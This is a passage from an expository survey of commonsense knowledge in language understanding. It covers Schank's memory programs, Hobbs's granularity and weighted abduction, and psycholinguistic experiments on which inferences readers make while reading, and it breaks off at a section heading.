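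Kolodner illustrated the method with the question of when Vance last saw an oil field in the Middle East. A memory may have no category for oil fields, but it can be searched using inferences that the question doesn't state. An oil field is a large sight, so Vance may have seen it while sightseeing during a trip to the Middle East. People don't visit oil fields on holiday, so it was probably a diplomatic trip, perhaps to Saudi Arabia, which has the largest fields. In one recorded session, a user asked CYRUS whether Vance's wife had ever met Mrs Begin, the wife of Israel's prime minister. The program inferred that they would have met at a social occasion connected with politics, and found a state dinner in Israel in January 1980.

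CYRUS also used stored episodes to fill gaps in new stories. A report of Vance's trip to Madrid mentioned no press conference, but the program assumed he had held one there because its earlier records of European trips included one. The next trip was the sixth in that group, enough for the program to review its conclusions about them, and it dropped the idea that such trips include press conferences.

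When Edmund Muskie succeeded Vance in 1980, Kolodner started a second memory for him with the same categories. The two memories soon differed. Eight of the first ten meetings in Vance's memory were about the Camp David Accords between Egypt and Israel, and CYRUS came to expect his meetings to concern Arab-Israeli peace. It later expected his meetings with Russians to be in Moscow and about limiting nuclear arms. From Muskie's record it learned only that his meetings with Russians were with the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko.

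The two records differed in quality as well as content, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems that different experiences produce different general knowledge. People had coded most of Vance's stories by hand, including the topics of his meetings. Muskie's came from a program that skimmed news reports and often missed the topic, and CYRUS could not generalise about topics it had never received.

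Another Yale program, IPP, read newspaper reports of terrorism. *Generalization as a Part of Understanding* (Lebowitz, 1980) shows it reading three reports of kidnappings in Italy, whose victims were a retired industrialist, a building contractor and a shoe manufacturer. After the second, IPP formed the tentative generalization that kidnappers in Italy take businessmen. While reading the third, it used the kidnapping and the Italian setting to predict that the victim would be a businessman. If a later report left out the victim's occupation, the program could fill it in. By the time of the paper, IPP had processed more than 500 stories and represented 60 to 70 per cent of them accurately. Two stories are weak evidence for a generalization, but people also generalize from very few cases.

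These programs led to case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and adapting its solution. Lockheed used one such system, CLAVIER, to arrange aircraft-type composite parts for baking in an industrial oven. Such systems show that stored cases are useful, but experiments are needed to test whether human memory finds cases in the same way.

### Reminded by pattern or by surface

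Schank's theory predicts that a story will bring to mind earlier stories with the same pattern of goals, even if the characters and setting are different. Early results on problem solving were discouraging. Gick and Holyoak asked people how to destroy a tumour with radiation when a beam strong enough to kill it would also kill the flesh around it. The solution is to aim several weak beams at the tumour from different sides. About 10 per cent of people find this solution without help. About 30 per cent found it after reading a story about soldiers converging on a fort, and about 75 per cent did when they were also given a hint that the story might be relevant. Many people therefore had a useful story in memory but didn't think of it.

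Problem solving involves more than being reminded, so Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, tested reminding more directly. People read a large set of stories and later received new ones. Some resembled an earlier story in characters and events but had a different causal plot, and others had the same causal plot with different characters. The readers wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. They and other people also rated how well conclusions drawn from one story in a pair would apply to the other.

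People's memory for the stories depended mainly on surface likeness, while their ratings of how sound a match was depended on the shared plot. In another experiment, people could use plot to choose between possible matches, so they had not simply failed to store the plots. Gentner and colleagues presented the result as a challenge to the view, which they attributed to Schank among others, that people index memories by common goals and causes.

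Other researchers found more support for Schank. Wharton, Holyoak and Lange (1996), in *Remote analogical reminding*, used stories based on Aesop's fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. In one, John receives a rejection letter from Yale and tells his father that people from such universities are pretentious. Later, people read about Elle, a unicorn who fails to swim across a river and decides that there is probably nothing worth having on the other side. In the comparison story, Derrick fails to make the gymnastics team and blames his lack of talent. John's and Derrick's stories are about equally unlike the unicorn's on the surface, but only John's has the same theme.

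People were more often reminded of the story with the matching theme, and in one experiment the effect was still there after a week. They had not been trying to memorise the stories, since the researchers had asked them only to rate how easy the stories were to imagine. In a third experiment, the researchers tested whether people had thought of both stories and reported only the better match, and found that this did not explain the result.

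In earlier experiments, though, Wharton and colleagues had found a reliable advantage for matching themes only when people had read both a story with the same theme and a near miss, so that the two competed. The advantage was 24 percentage points then, and 12 when people had read only one of the two stories. A shared theme seems to help decide between two otherwise equal candidates, but it is a weaker cue when nothing else connects the stories. Reviewing later work in *Reviving inert knowledge* (2009), Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues still concluded that surface features, such as similar characters and settings, drive most remindings.

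People in these experiments read short stories about strangers, while Schank's examples came from people's own lives and from subjects they knew well. This difference is a possible defence of Schank, but expertise doesn't seem to remove the problem. In a study by Novick that Gentner and colleagues describe, expert mathematicians, like novices, often began by recalling problems that were only superficially similar, but the experts rejected them more quickly.

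The results weaken the theory's account of themes more than its account of scenes. Waiting rooms share chairs and magazines as well as a purpose, and Burger King resembles McDonald's in nearly every way a customer can see, so surface similarity is enough to produce the confusions that prompted the theory.

### Shared as far as experience is shared

If general knowledge grows out of episodes, people share it only as far as their experiences are alike. Schank accepted this and wrote that "One person's organization is not another's." He gave two reasons why commonsense knowledge is still shared. First, similar institutions give people similar experiences, such as ordering and paying, which customers do at restaurants everywhere. Second, people adjust what they know to what others know. A small child may think that getting into the car is part of going to a restaurant, and has to learn which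 parts of the routine are specific to the family. Stories about other people's experiences also help people adjust.

On the later theory, speakers who "do not bother to mention" that diners pay can safely rely on a hearer who has had similar experiences, directly or through others. The less common the experience, the greater the risk that the hearer will not fill in what was left out. If someone says that a new restaurant is just like Legal Seafood, a regular customer there will know to have money ready, but a visitor from another city may expect only fish.

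A proper test of this account would compare groups with different experiences, rather than students at one university, to see whether their knowledge differs in the ways their experiences do.

Schank's theory is also mainly about events. He noted that a listener who hears that an overflowing drain "ruined $20 worth of cleanser stored underneath" must know how kitchens and bathrooms are laid out. He assigned that knowledge to frames for rooms, which are mostly visual and are not MOPs, and did not develop the idea further. The listener must also know that water runs down and that it spoils cleaning powder, and few people could name the episode that taught them either fact.

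## Hobbs on granularity: how much detail a description needs

Hobbs worked on the kind of knowledge that Schank's remembered episodes explain least well, such as how water, surfaces and materials behave. Someone who hears that an overflowing drain ruined some cleanser needs to know that water runs down, but not which way each drop went. Hobbs's "Granularity", a four-page conference paper from 1985, is about how much detail a person needs to reason about a situation.

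Hobbs's example was a road. Someone planning a trip can think of it as a line between towns. Someone crossing it has to think of it as a surface, because its width determines how long they will be in the traffic. A crew digging it up treats it as a volume. A driver treats it as a surface when keeping to a lane and as a volume when slowing down for a pothole. The road always has length, width and depth, but the person's purpose determines which of them matter. In *Sketch of an Ontology Underlying the Way We Talk about the World*, Hobbs later wrote that people are very good at making up "small, on-the-spot theories" that include only what concerns them at the moment.

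### When two things count as the same

Hobbs's definition of granularity uses predicates, which are properties or relations that can be true or false of a thing, such as "is south of the bridge". Let R be the set of predicates that are relevant to the purpose at hand. Then:

x ∼ y if and only if, for every p in R, p(x) and p(y) are both true or both false.

In words, x and y are indistinguishable when no relevant predicate tells them apart, however much they differ in other ways.

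Suppose a traveller wants to know only which towns a road passes through and whether each town comes before or after a bridge. Two spots side by side in different lanes are in the same town and on the same side of the bridge, so they are indistinguishable for this purpose. If the traveller groups such spots together, each strip across the road becomes a single point, and the points form a line.

The grouping works because every relevant predicate is true of all the spots in a group or of none of them. If one spot in a strip is in Bedford, the whole strip is, so the traveller can say that the point is in Bedford. "Is in the left lane" is true of some spots in the strip and false of others, so the simpler theory has to leave it out. The traveller can then reason about a few dozen points instead of millions of spots. The simpler theory is no longer adequate when the purpose changes, for example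 when the traveller has to get into the left lane to turn.

If the only relevant fact about a place is its country, any two places in Italy are indistinguishable, and the groups have sharp edges. The edges are less clear when people treat things as the same because they are close together. Suppose that any two points less than a centimetre apart count as the same place. A may be that close to B, and B to C, while A and C are nearly two centimetres apart. Any line between groups will then separate some points that are supposed to be indistinguishable. Hobbs used the term "idealisation" for drawing such lines anyway.

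Hobbs used temperature to show how much arbitrariness this involves. Suppose that people can't distinguish temperatures less than one degree apart, and that they sort temperatures into tens, such as the fifties and the sixties. A reading of 59.6 goes into the fifties, though nobody could tell it from 60.2. The same problem affects every temperature within one degree of either end of a group, so the choice is arbitrary for two degrees in every ten, or 20 per cent of cases. If people sort into hundreds, it is arbitrary for two degrees in every hundred, or 2 per cent. A coarser theory therefore involves fewer arbitrary choices, but it can be used to answer fewer questions. For example, knowing only that the temperature is between 0 and 100 doesn't help someone choose a coat.

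### Moving between levels

People who use many simple theories need rules for moving between them, which Hobbs called articulation axioms. In his example, the commander of a ship can usually think of it as one object with a position and a course. When something breaks in the engine room, he has to think about the engine and its parts. An articulation axiom, such as "a ship whose engine has stopped can't keep up its speed," connects the two levels. The commander can then work out how a broken part will affect the voyage, and he can forget about the part once the crew has repaired it.

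*Word meaning and world knowledge*, a later handbook chapter by Hobbs, applies the same idea to a library book. A librarian normally treats the book as one indivisible thing with a place on a shelf and a borrower. Its contents and size matter when the librarian has to decide where it belongs, and rules for assigning a place by subject and size connect this more detailed view to the simpler one.

On this account, a person's knowledge consists of one large general theory, many small ones, and axioms that link them. The person uses the general theory to choose a small theory for the situation, then does most of the reasoning within it.

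Choosing the small theory is the weakest part of the account. The definition assumes that somebody already knows which predicates are relevant. Mani, in *A Theory of Granularity and its Application to Problems of Polysemy*, restates Hobbs's definition in these terms but adds that the level of granularity determines which predicates are relevant. This is circular, since each must be known before the other. A goal can break the circle, because someone who wants to cross a road has reason to care about its width. But they must already know a good deal about roads and traffic to see that width affects their safety. Schank's programs had similar difficulty selecting a script.

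### The same car

Hobbs's 1985 paper is about reasoning at changing levels of detail. It does not offer a theory of what speakers omit or study conversations or texts. Its clearest point about language is that the meaning of a phrase can depend on the grain, or level of detail. Two people who say they drive "the same car" may share one vehicle or own two of the same model. On Hobbs's account, "the same" can mean indistinguishable in the relevant respects. Two cars from one production line are the same to a buyer comparing makes and engines, but a police officer tracing a number plate needs to tell them apart.

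Listeners need unstated knowledge to work out the grain a speaker has in mind, because speakers rarely state it. A woman who says that a friend has bought the same car as hers doesn't add that she means the model, because she expects the listener to know that people seldom buy a car that someone else is still driving. If the listener picks the wrong grain, he will misunderstand her even though he knows every word.

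Granularity also helps with deciding when to stop listing what people left unsaid, a problem raised by Garfinkel's two-column exercise. Under Grice's maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires, and Hobbs's definition offers one way to specify that amount, as enough to settle the relevant predicates. It also means that many details missing from a conversation are not unstated knowledge in the strict sense. The student's account doesn't mention what metal was in the coin Dana put in the meter, for example, but nobody needs to know that to understand the story. Anyone who counts what a text leaves unstated has to choose a grain first, and a finer one will produce a longer list.

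Mani extended the idea to words that can mean either a whole event or one part of it. "The painting lasted three hours" may refer to the work of painting or to a flimsy picture that soon fell apart. "John's construction of the roof frame was done yesterday" may refer to the building work or to the finished frame, and for many purposes the listener needn't decide which. Mani thought that communication would become very inefficient if speakers made every aspect of a word's meaning explicit. This is closer than Hobbs's paper to a claim about what speakers omit, but Mani supported it with invented sentences and did not measure how often speakers leave such meanings unspecified.

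### Shifts of grain in real texts

More than twenty years after Hobbs's paper, Mulkar-Mehta, Hobbs and Hovy looked for changes of grain in published writing. One example in their paper, *Granularity in Natural Language Discourse*, is a sports report in which the San Francisco 49ers moved ahead 7–3 when William Floyd scored a touchdown. The mention of the touchdown describes in finer detail how the team moved ahead. They proposed that a text changes grain when it relates a whole to its parts, or an outcome to the smaller events that caused it.

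To test the proposal, they took pairs of paragraphs from 37 articles: ten about travel, ten about games and seventeen from the news. Five people recruited online judged whether one paragraph in each pair described part of the event in the other, whether one was more detailed, and whether one event came after the other. All five agreed on 33 of the 37 pairs, finding a change of grain in 23 and none in ten. The average agreement between any two judges was 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1.

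All four disagreements were about news articles, so the judges were unanimous on only 13 of the 17 news pairs. One disputed article reported that ethnic Albanians marched through Istanbul, then that the police kept them from a consulate but let them demonstrate nearby. Some judges thought the demonstration was part of the march, and others thought it happened afterwards.

The agreement is weaker evidence than the figures suggest, because the judges could see and endorse one another's comments. Mulkar-Mehta and colleagues also had to drop a question about whether one paragraph caused the other, because people understood it differently. In one article, a traveller caught a train to reach a remote point in Hunan. Some judges thought the train journey caused the visit, and others thought the wish to visit caused the journey.

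The study also tests something narrower than Hobbs's definition. A road seen as a line is not a part of the road seen as a surface, so the part-whole test would miss his own first example. The researchers also required both levels of detail to appear in the text, so their results concern only details that writers stated. Still, the results suggest that readers largely agree about which of two stated descriptions is finer, which supports the claim that such knowledge is shared, at least for travel writing and accounts of games.

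In *Applications and Discovery of Granularity Structures in Natural Language Discourse* (2011), the same researchers proposed a program that would find changes of grain automatically. It would collect pairs of parts and wholes, for both things and events. If one sentence mentioned a player and a touchdown, and another the player's team and the game, the program would conclude that the first event helped cause the second. The researchers described how they would evaluate the program but reported no results in that paper.

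Their worked example shows the knowledge such a program would need. It begins with the 49ers losing to the Green Bay Packers, and then two touchdown passes by Brett Favre put the 49ers ahead. Favre was the Packers' quarterback, but the researchers listed him as part of the 49ers, and one of their sample questions asks how the 49ers won a game that they had lost. A program with those pairs would reason correctly from them to a false conclusion. A football fan would notice the mistake at once, but not every adult knows enough about football to do so.

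### What a reader needs before opening an encyclopedia

Hobbs built granularity into TACITUS (The Abductive Commonsense Inference Text Understanding System), an SRI project to write out commonsense theories for reading texts about machines. *Overview of the TACITUS Project* explains that the texts were casualty reports, which were freely written messages about machinery breakdowns. The aim was to interpret the messages well enough for a computer to route them and extract information from them.

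Hobbs wanted to write down what people must know before they can read an encyclopedia, while other projects were trying to store the contents of one. So his group started with very general theories of systems, scales, time, space, causes and materials, and defined ordinary words in terms of them. A scale, for example, is an ordered set of things with a relation that sets its grain by specifying which of them are indistinguishable. Things "range" from one point to another if they lie along part of a scale and reach both ends of that part. This definition covers buffalo that range from Texas to Saskatchewan, test scores that range from 1100 to 1550, and behaviour that ranges from sullen to vicious.

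The definition of "wear" shows why the project needed granularity. Each turn of a shaft rubs away so little metal that the bearing is indistinguishable from how it was before, but after enough turns the difference is visible. As with the points a centimetre apart, many steps too small to notice add up to a noticeable one.

People use such knowledge without noticing it. Few speakers who say that a salary "reached" a figure notice that they are treating money as a path with places along it, a comparison that Hobbs's theories make explicit. This lack of awareness fits the claim that commonsense knowledge is tacit, but it doesn't show that people store the knowledge in the form Hobbs gave it. He judged his theories mainly by "elegance, whatever that is", and said it wouldn't disturb him if they failed to predict when a valve would close, as long as they could handle spatial metaphors in talk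 about economics. His standard was whether the theories could interpret language, and he did not test them against people's memory or reading speed.

### "The Boston office called"

To use this knowledge, TACITUS had to work out what a sentence left unstated. It did this by abduction, which is inference to the assumptions that would best explain what someone has observed or heard. For example, a person who sees wet streets may infer that it has rained, but may be wrong, since a street-cleaning lorry could have passed. Hobbs, Stickel and colleagues (1993) proposed in *Interpretation As Abduction* that to interpret a text is to find the minimal explanation of why it would be true. The listener tries to prove the sentence's content from what she and the speaker mutually know, and assumes whatever she can't prove.

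One example from Hobbs and his colleagues is the sentence "The Boston office called." Offices don't make telephone calls, and the connection between the office and Boston is left unstated. The first step is to write down the literal content, leaving these gaps open: there was a call by x, x is a person, x has some connection with y, y is an office, z is Boston, and z has some connection with y.

Each of these six pieces has a cost for assuming it without proof. The cost is low for what the speaker probably means as new information and high for what the listener should already be able to identify. The amounts in the table are illustrative. Norvig and Wilensky, two Berkeley computer scientists who reviewed the theory, use $3 and $10 for these two kinds of information in their own example, and the theory set a cost of $20 for leaving the connection between two nouns unexplained.

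| Piece of the sentence | Price if assumed | How the listener settles it | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| x called | $3 | She has no proof, so she assumes it | $3 |
| x is a person | $10 | She knows a man, John, who is a person | $0 |
| x has some connection with y | $20 | John works for the office, and working for something is a connection | $0 |
| y is an office | $10 | She knows that the firm has such an office | $0 |
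| z is Boston | $10 | She knows the city | $0 |
| z has some connection with y | $20 | The office is in Boston, and being in a place is a connection | $0 |

Assuming all six pieces would cost $73, but the proofs reduce the cost to $3. They also supply what the speaker left unsaid, which is that somebody who works for the firm's Boston office made the call. The listener only has to assume that there was a call, which is what the speaker wanted to tell her.

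The listener can find this interpretation only if she has the right knowledge. Anyone in the community can be expected to know that offices have staff who make calls on the office's behalf, but only people who deal with this firm know that it has an office in Boston. If she knows of two offices, one in Boston and one in New York that handles Boston customers, both readings cost $3, and she needs something else to choose between them.

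The weights also give a way to measure the length of a bridge, which Clark's rule of the shortest bridge lacked. Hobbs and colleagues called their method weighted abduction, and in it the best bridge is the one with the lowest total weight.

The method can also pass the cost of an assumption down through a rule. Norvig and Wilensky's *A Critical Evaluation of Commensurable Abduction Models for Semantic Interpretation* illustrates this with a version of Bar-Hillel's sentence, "The box is in the pen." Assuming the box and the pen costs $10 each, and assuming that one is in the other costs $3, for a total of $23. One rule states that a fenced enclosure is a pen, and replaces the $10 assumption with three of $3 each: that the thing is an enclosure, that it has a fence, and that nothing else rules it out. Another rule states that to be in something is to be inside an enclosure. The enclosure has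 already been assumed, so it adds no further cost, and being inside it costs only $1.80. The total falls to $20.80, compared with at least $21.70 for a writing pen, which costs $9 to assume but does nothing to explain "in".

The rules therefore select the enclosure, though none of them involves size, which Bar-Hillel thought readers had to use. But the success is partly luck. For "The pen is in the box", Norvig and Wilensky found that the same rules give $20.80 whether the pen is a writing pen, an enclosure or a female swan (a rare meaning of the word). To get the right answer, somebody has to add facts about what people keep in boxes or adjust the numbers to reflect how common each meaning is.

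### Where the costs come from

Norvig and Wilensky mainly criticized the adjustment of the numbers. They welcomed the idea of comparing all kinds of evidence on one scale, but thought that a single number had to represent too many things. It had to capture how likely an assumption is, how closely ideas are related, how common a word's meaning is and how good an explanation is, and these can conflict. If a magician pulls a rabbit out of a hat, the explanation that the rabbit appeared by magic accounts for everything but is very hard to believe, while the explanation that he slipped it in somehow is easy to believe but leaves out the details. A casual spectator will be content with the second explanation, but a rival who wants to steal the trick will need more detail.

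The same criticism applies to the level of detail a listener needs. A mechanic who reads that a lube-oil alarm went off has to know that the alarm responds to low oil pressure. A worker told to fetch a box of lube-oil alarms from the warehouse may not need to know what the oil has to do with the alarm. The fixed $20 cost of leaving the connection unexplained suits the mechanic but is too high for the warehouse worker. The cost ought to depend on the listener's purpose, which again raises the question of who decides what is relevant.

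Norvig and Wilensky also found sentences that the method handles badly whatever costs are assigned. A listener using it who hears "Mary said she had killed herself" can assume, at a cost of $6, that Mary said it and that she killed herself, without noticing that the dead can't speak. The method has no way to check for the contradiction before accepting this low-cost reading. It also treats the sentence as true, which rules out the possibility that Mary, or the person reporting her words, is lying.

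Some of these difficulties have partial remedies. *Weighted Abduction For Plan Ascription* (Appelt and Pollack, 1992) sketches a formal account of what the weights mean, for a program that infers people's plans from their actions. Hobbs (2023), in *Publications in Discourse Analysis*, lists a 2011 paper on carrying out weighted abduction in Markov logic, which interprets weighted logical rules in terms of probability. A formal meaning makes the weights consistent with one another, but someone still has to determine their values. In his handbook chapter, Hobbs described choosing the right inferences for a word in its context as "far from a solved problem".

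Real-world probabilities are an obvious source, and Charniak and Goldman had already switched to them because they too were unhappy with arbitrary costs. Norvig and Wilensky showed that these probabilities don't always match what readers conclude. After "Jack got a rope. He killed himself," readers assume that he hanged himself with that rope, though the two events could be years apart. Charniak and Goldman's model gave hanging a probability of only about 0.3.

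In another of their examples, Jack wants to tie a mattress to the top of his car and also feels like killing himself. He gets some rope. People who want to tie down a mattress are far more likely to get a rope than people who feel suicidal, so a model based on real frequencies would strongly favor the mattress interpretation. But most of the people Norvig and Wilensky asked found the text confusing. They saw both interpretations and couldn't choose between them.

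## Reading-time and brain-response experiments: which inferences readers make

Norvig and Wilensky asked people about the rope and the mattress after they had read the text. The answers, like the results of recall tests, don't show whether readers drew a conclusion while reading or only when asked. To find out, psychologists have measured how long people take to read each sentence and recorded their brains' electrical activity as they read.

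### Why timing matters

Noordman, Vonk and colleagues, in *Causal Inferences and World Knowledge*, describe an experiment with a text about spray cans. One sentence read, "Chlorine compounds make good propellants, because they react with almost no other substance." To follow the "because", a reader has to infer that a propellant must not react with the product in the can. A questionnaire had confirmed that people similar to the participants did not already know this.

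For some readers, an earlier sentence stated the premise. If the others inferred it while reading, they should have spent longer on the "because" sentence. They took 3,921 milliseconds, against 3,807 for readers who had seen the premise, but the difference was not reliable. After the text, everyone judged whether a statement of the premise was true. Readers who had not seen it took 2,955 milliseconds, against 2,657 for those who had, and this difference was reliable. They had apparently put off the inference until the question required it. A researcher who only questioned them afterwards could easily have concluded that they had fully understood the sentence while reading it.

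In a follow-up, the earlier sentence stated the opposite, that propellants must combine with the product in the can. When the researchers asked people to check the texts for possible improvements, 76 per cent missed the contradiction. Even among people who knew a text might contain an inconsistency, 45 per cent missed it.

### Horace's beer

Haviland and Clark (1974), in *What's new?*, used reading times to test whether bridging from one sentence to the next takes extra time. Sixteen people read sentences one at a time and pressed a button when they felt they had understood each one. In some sequences the link was explicit, as in "Horace got some beer out of the car. The beer was warm." In others, Horace got some picnic supplies out of the car, and readers had to infer that these included beer.

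Over 68 sequences, people took 835 milliseconds to read the second sentence when the first had mentioned the thing directly and 1,016 when they had to infer it, a delay of about 180 milliseconds. But the direct version also repeated a word, such as "beer", which might have made it easier to read the second time. In another experiment, the indirect version therefore began by saying that Horace was especially fond of beer, which mentions beer but no particular quantity of it. The delay was still about 140 milliseconds.

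A third experiment, with 27 people, used words such as "again" and "still". In one example, "This Christmas he got drunk again" followed a sentence saying that Larry had become smashed the Christmas before, that he had gone to a lot of parties, or that he couldn't stay sober. Across all the sequences of each type, people took an average of 1,323, 1,397 and 1,388 milliseconds, respectively, to read the second sentence. Clark and Haviland counted both of the longer times as support for their theory. Readers need some knowledge of parties to infer drunkenness from them, but little more than English to get from "couldn't stay sober" to "got drunk". A delay therefore shows that readers did extra work, but not necessarily that they used knowledge of the world.

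A short reading time is also hard to interpret by itself. The psychologist Gail McKoon pointed out that readers might move on quickly because they immediately see that a pronoun makes no sense.

### The minimalist hypothesis

Haviland and Clark tested links that readers need to understand the second sentence. Readers could make unlimited further inferences, but their mental capacity is limited. By the end of the 1980s, researchers largely agreed that readers make the inferences needed to make a text coherent and seldom make others. In 1992, McKoon and Roger Ratcliff proposed a stricter version, which they called the minimalist hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, readers without a special goal or strategy make only those inferences that rest on easily available information or are needed for local coherence.

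Local coherence is the connection between neighbouring parts of a text. *Online inference making and comprehension monitoring in children during reading* gives the example of children who take a dog for a walk, after which "it", "the hound" or "the animal" runs off. The reader has to link whichever expression is used to the dog.

Suppose a story says that Ann put on her boots, went into the garden and dug up all the roses. A minimalist would expect a reader to understand that one woman did these things in that order. On this view, the reader need not infer why she dug up the roses (they might be diseased, or she might be moving house) unless a reason comes to mind easily or a later sentence depends on it.

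McKoon and Ratcliff ran experiments on how much readers do automatically. In one set, described in McKoon's technical report *Reading* (1991), people read three-sentence texts about a man and a woman, such as John and Mary. The last sentence named both and then used a pronoun that could refer to only one of them. The words appeared one at a time for 250 milliseconds each, which is close to students' normal reading speed. Just before the pronoun or some time after it, a name appeared, and people indicated as quickly as they could whether it had been in the text.

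If readers work out that "she" is Mary, they should recognise "Mary" faster relative to "John" after the pronoun than before it. In one experiment, responses were slower at the end of the sentence than before the pronoun, by 22 milliseconds for the right name and 41 for the wrong one, but this difference was not reliable. Four experiments with 157 people showed no reliable advantage for the right name.

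The advantage did appear when the researchers used one-sentence texts, showed each word for much longer and always asked afterwards who had done what. Showing the words slowly in the longer texts did not produce it, even with questions about the pronoun. McKoon concluded that people can work out who a pronoun refers to but do not always do it automatically. When two characters are equally prominent, readers may attach the new information to both.

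Readers still made some kinds of links despite the fast presentation. When a story about a burglar later mentioned "the criminal", they became faster at recognising both "burglar" and "garage", a word that had appeared with "burglar" earlier.

These results support the minimalist view that readers do less than full understanding requires. But they also pose a problem for that view, because connecting a pronoun to the right person is a standard example of local coherence, and these readers apparently didn't do it. Either local coherence requires less than most people would suppose, or readers sometimes do without it. McKoon warned that the texts were unusual, since writers normally use a pronoun when one character is already the focus of attention.

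### The constructionist reply

The psychologists Arthur Graesser, Murray Singer and Tom Trabasso proposed the main opposing theory, called constructionist, in *Constructing inferences during narrative text comprehension* (1994). They argued that readers search for meaning, an idea close to Bartlett's, by trying to build a coherent picture of the situation and to explain why things happen in it. On this view, someone reading about Ann will want to know why she dug up the roses and will try to supply a goal or a cause. The theory also limits what readers infer, since it holds that under most conditions they construct some of the possible information but not all of it.

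Debra Long, Jonathan Golding and Graesser found that readers spontaneously infer the larger goal behind a character's action in a story. But *Superordinate Goal Inferences* notes that this evidence came from tests with a long delay between the sentence and the test word. A minimalist could answer that readers had used the extra time to make the inference deliberately.

Edward O'Brien, Jerome Myers and others found in experiments that readers made inferences about the main character from information given much earlier, even when neighbouring sentences already fitted together. For example, a reader would notice that a man introduced as a vegetarian some paragraphs earlier was now ordering a steak. Noordman and colleagues concluded that it was too strong to claim that readers attend only to local coherence.

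Critics also objected that the minimalist hypothesis was badly defined. Singer, Graesser and Trabasso (1994) listed this first among its shortcomings in *Minimal or Global Inference during Reading*. The term "easily available" is especially loose. Unless someone can specify in advance which information is easily available, a minimalist can say that any inference readers turn out to make relied on it. Thorndyke and Yekovich had made much the same complaint about schema theory.

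Alan Garnham, a psychologist at Sussex, went further in *Minimalism versus constructionism*, calling minimalism a hedged and less testable version of an older theory. He thought its only unhedged prediction was that readers make the inferences local coherence requires. He considered this false because people who lack the necessary knowledge, such as the spray-can readers, don't make those inferences while reading. Garnham also argued that readers often have to picture the situation to connect two neighbouring sentences, which is the process constructionists describe. He therefore considered the choice between the theories a false one and thought a good theory would be both constructionist and approximately minimalist.

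### What readers know and what they want

Researchers began to study what makes readers more likely to make an inference, rather than which types they always make. Noordman and colleagues varied the readers' task and how familiar the missing link was. The table gives average reading times, in milliseconds, for the part of the text where readers needed the link.

| Link | Readers' task | Link stated earlier | Link left out | Reliable difference? |
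|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | Read the text | 3,807 | 3,921 | No |
| Unfamiliar | Answer a question about this link | 4,700 | 5,411 | Yes |
| Unfamiliar | Answer a question about another part of the text | 4,243 | 4,014 | No |
| Unfamiliar | Judge whether each sentence is consistent with what came before | 5,478 | 6,093 | Yes |
| Familiar | Read the text | 1,473 | 1,536 | Yes |

Readers with a question such as "How do spray cans work?" in mind took about 0.7 seconds longer to read the sentence when the premise was missing, which suggests that they were inferring it. A question about a different part of the text had no such effect.

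The familiar link came from a story about a girl looking for a room to rent. One room was large, *but* its rules did not allow music. The "but" makes sense if the girl wants to play an instrument. Readers who had not been told this took 63 milliseconds longer to read the "but" clause. Afterwards they confirmed the missing information about as quickly as the other readers, which suggests that they had already inferred it.

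Knowledge made a similar difference when the researchers gave the same economics texts to experts and non-experts. The non-experts knew the concepts but did not infer the causal relations between them. The experts inferred these relations even without a "because" in the text. Which knowledge is easily available therefore depends on the reader. This matters for the claim that commonsense knowledge is shared, because a writer can count on every reader to make an inference only if every reader has the knowledge ready.

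### Sunburn and the N400

Most reading-time studies time whole sentences, so they can't show which word caused a delay. Electrodes on the scalp can record the brain's response to each word. This response includes a negative voltage wave, called the N400, that peaks about 400 milliseconds after the word appears. The N400 is smaller when the word fits easily with its context and with what the reader knows.

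In *Establishing Causal Coherence across Sentences* (2011), Kuperberg, Paczynski and Ditman used this measure to test three-sentence stories. One ended with Jill sunburned on Monday. In the strongly connected version, Jill had very fair skin and forgot her sunscreen. In the intermediate version, she had fair skin but usually remembered sunscreen, so readers had to infer that she forgot it this time. In the unrelated version, her skin always tanned well and she always wore sunscreen, which left the sunburn unexplained.

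The last sentence was the same in every version, so the researchers could compare responses to the same word. They also matched the versions on a statistical measure of how closely that word was related to the other words in the story. If readers only associated "sunburn" with "sunscreen" and "skin", the N400 should have been similar in all three versions.

Before the main experiment, the researchers asked twelve students why the final event happened. For 81 per cent of the intermediate stories, the students gave roughly the explanation the researchers expected, such as that Jill had forgotten her sunscreen, though the story never said so. This is modest evidence that such knowledge is shared, at least among students at one university.

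In the main experiment, 21 students read 159 stories each. The N400 was largest for words in unrelated stories, smaller for words in strongly connected ones, and generally in between for words in intermediate ones. But for words at the end of the sentence, the N400 along the middle of the scalp was as small in the intermediate stories as in the strongly connected ones. Kuperberg and colleagues concluded that readers can use even a fairly complex causal inference at the earliest stages of processing a word's meaning. They found no sign that readers first noticed a gap and then repaired it in a later step.

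The procedure may have encouraged readers to make these inferences. After every story, students rated how easy it was to connect the last sentence to the first two. The words of that last sentence appeared 600 milliseconds apart, more than twice the interval in McKoon's fast experiments, so a minimalist could attribute the result to a strategy. The inference about Jill's sunscreen is also needed for local coherence, so both theories allow for it.

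Earlier experiments by Janice Keenan, Myers and others measured reading times for similar stories. In one example, Joey's body was covered in bruises the next day. People read that sentence fastest if his brother had punched him, more slowly if his brother had become furiously angry with him, and slowest if Joey had gone to a neighbour's house to play. But when given a cue later, they remembered it best if they had read about the angry brother. One explanation is that working out for themselves that the brother had hit Joey made the sentence more memorable. If so, readers may remember a text better when it leaves something for them to infer.

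Not every brain study suggests that readers use knowledge this early. In work that Kuperberg and colleagues summarise, Petra Burkhardt had people read that a student had been shot, killed or found dead, and then that the press had reported something about "the pistol". When the first sentence did not mention shooting, "pistol" produced a larger late positive wave but not a larger N400. Burkhardt took the late wave as a sign that readers were adding the shooting to their picture of the event.

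In *ERP indicators of text integration*, Yang, Perfetti and Schmalhofer (2007) measured the N400 as people read the word "explosion" after a sentence in which a bomb hit the ground. The N400 was smaller if the sentence also said that the bomb had exploded or blown up than if readers had to infer it. Since "blew up" and "explosion" are close in meaning, part of this reduction may come from the words rather than the event. Kuperberg and colleagues matched their stories to rule out this kind of explanation. Together, these studies suggest that readers often bring in background knowledge within half a second, but not that they always do it in the same way.

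### Readers who find it harder

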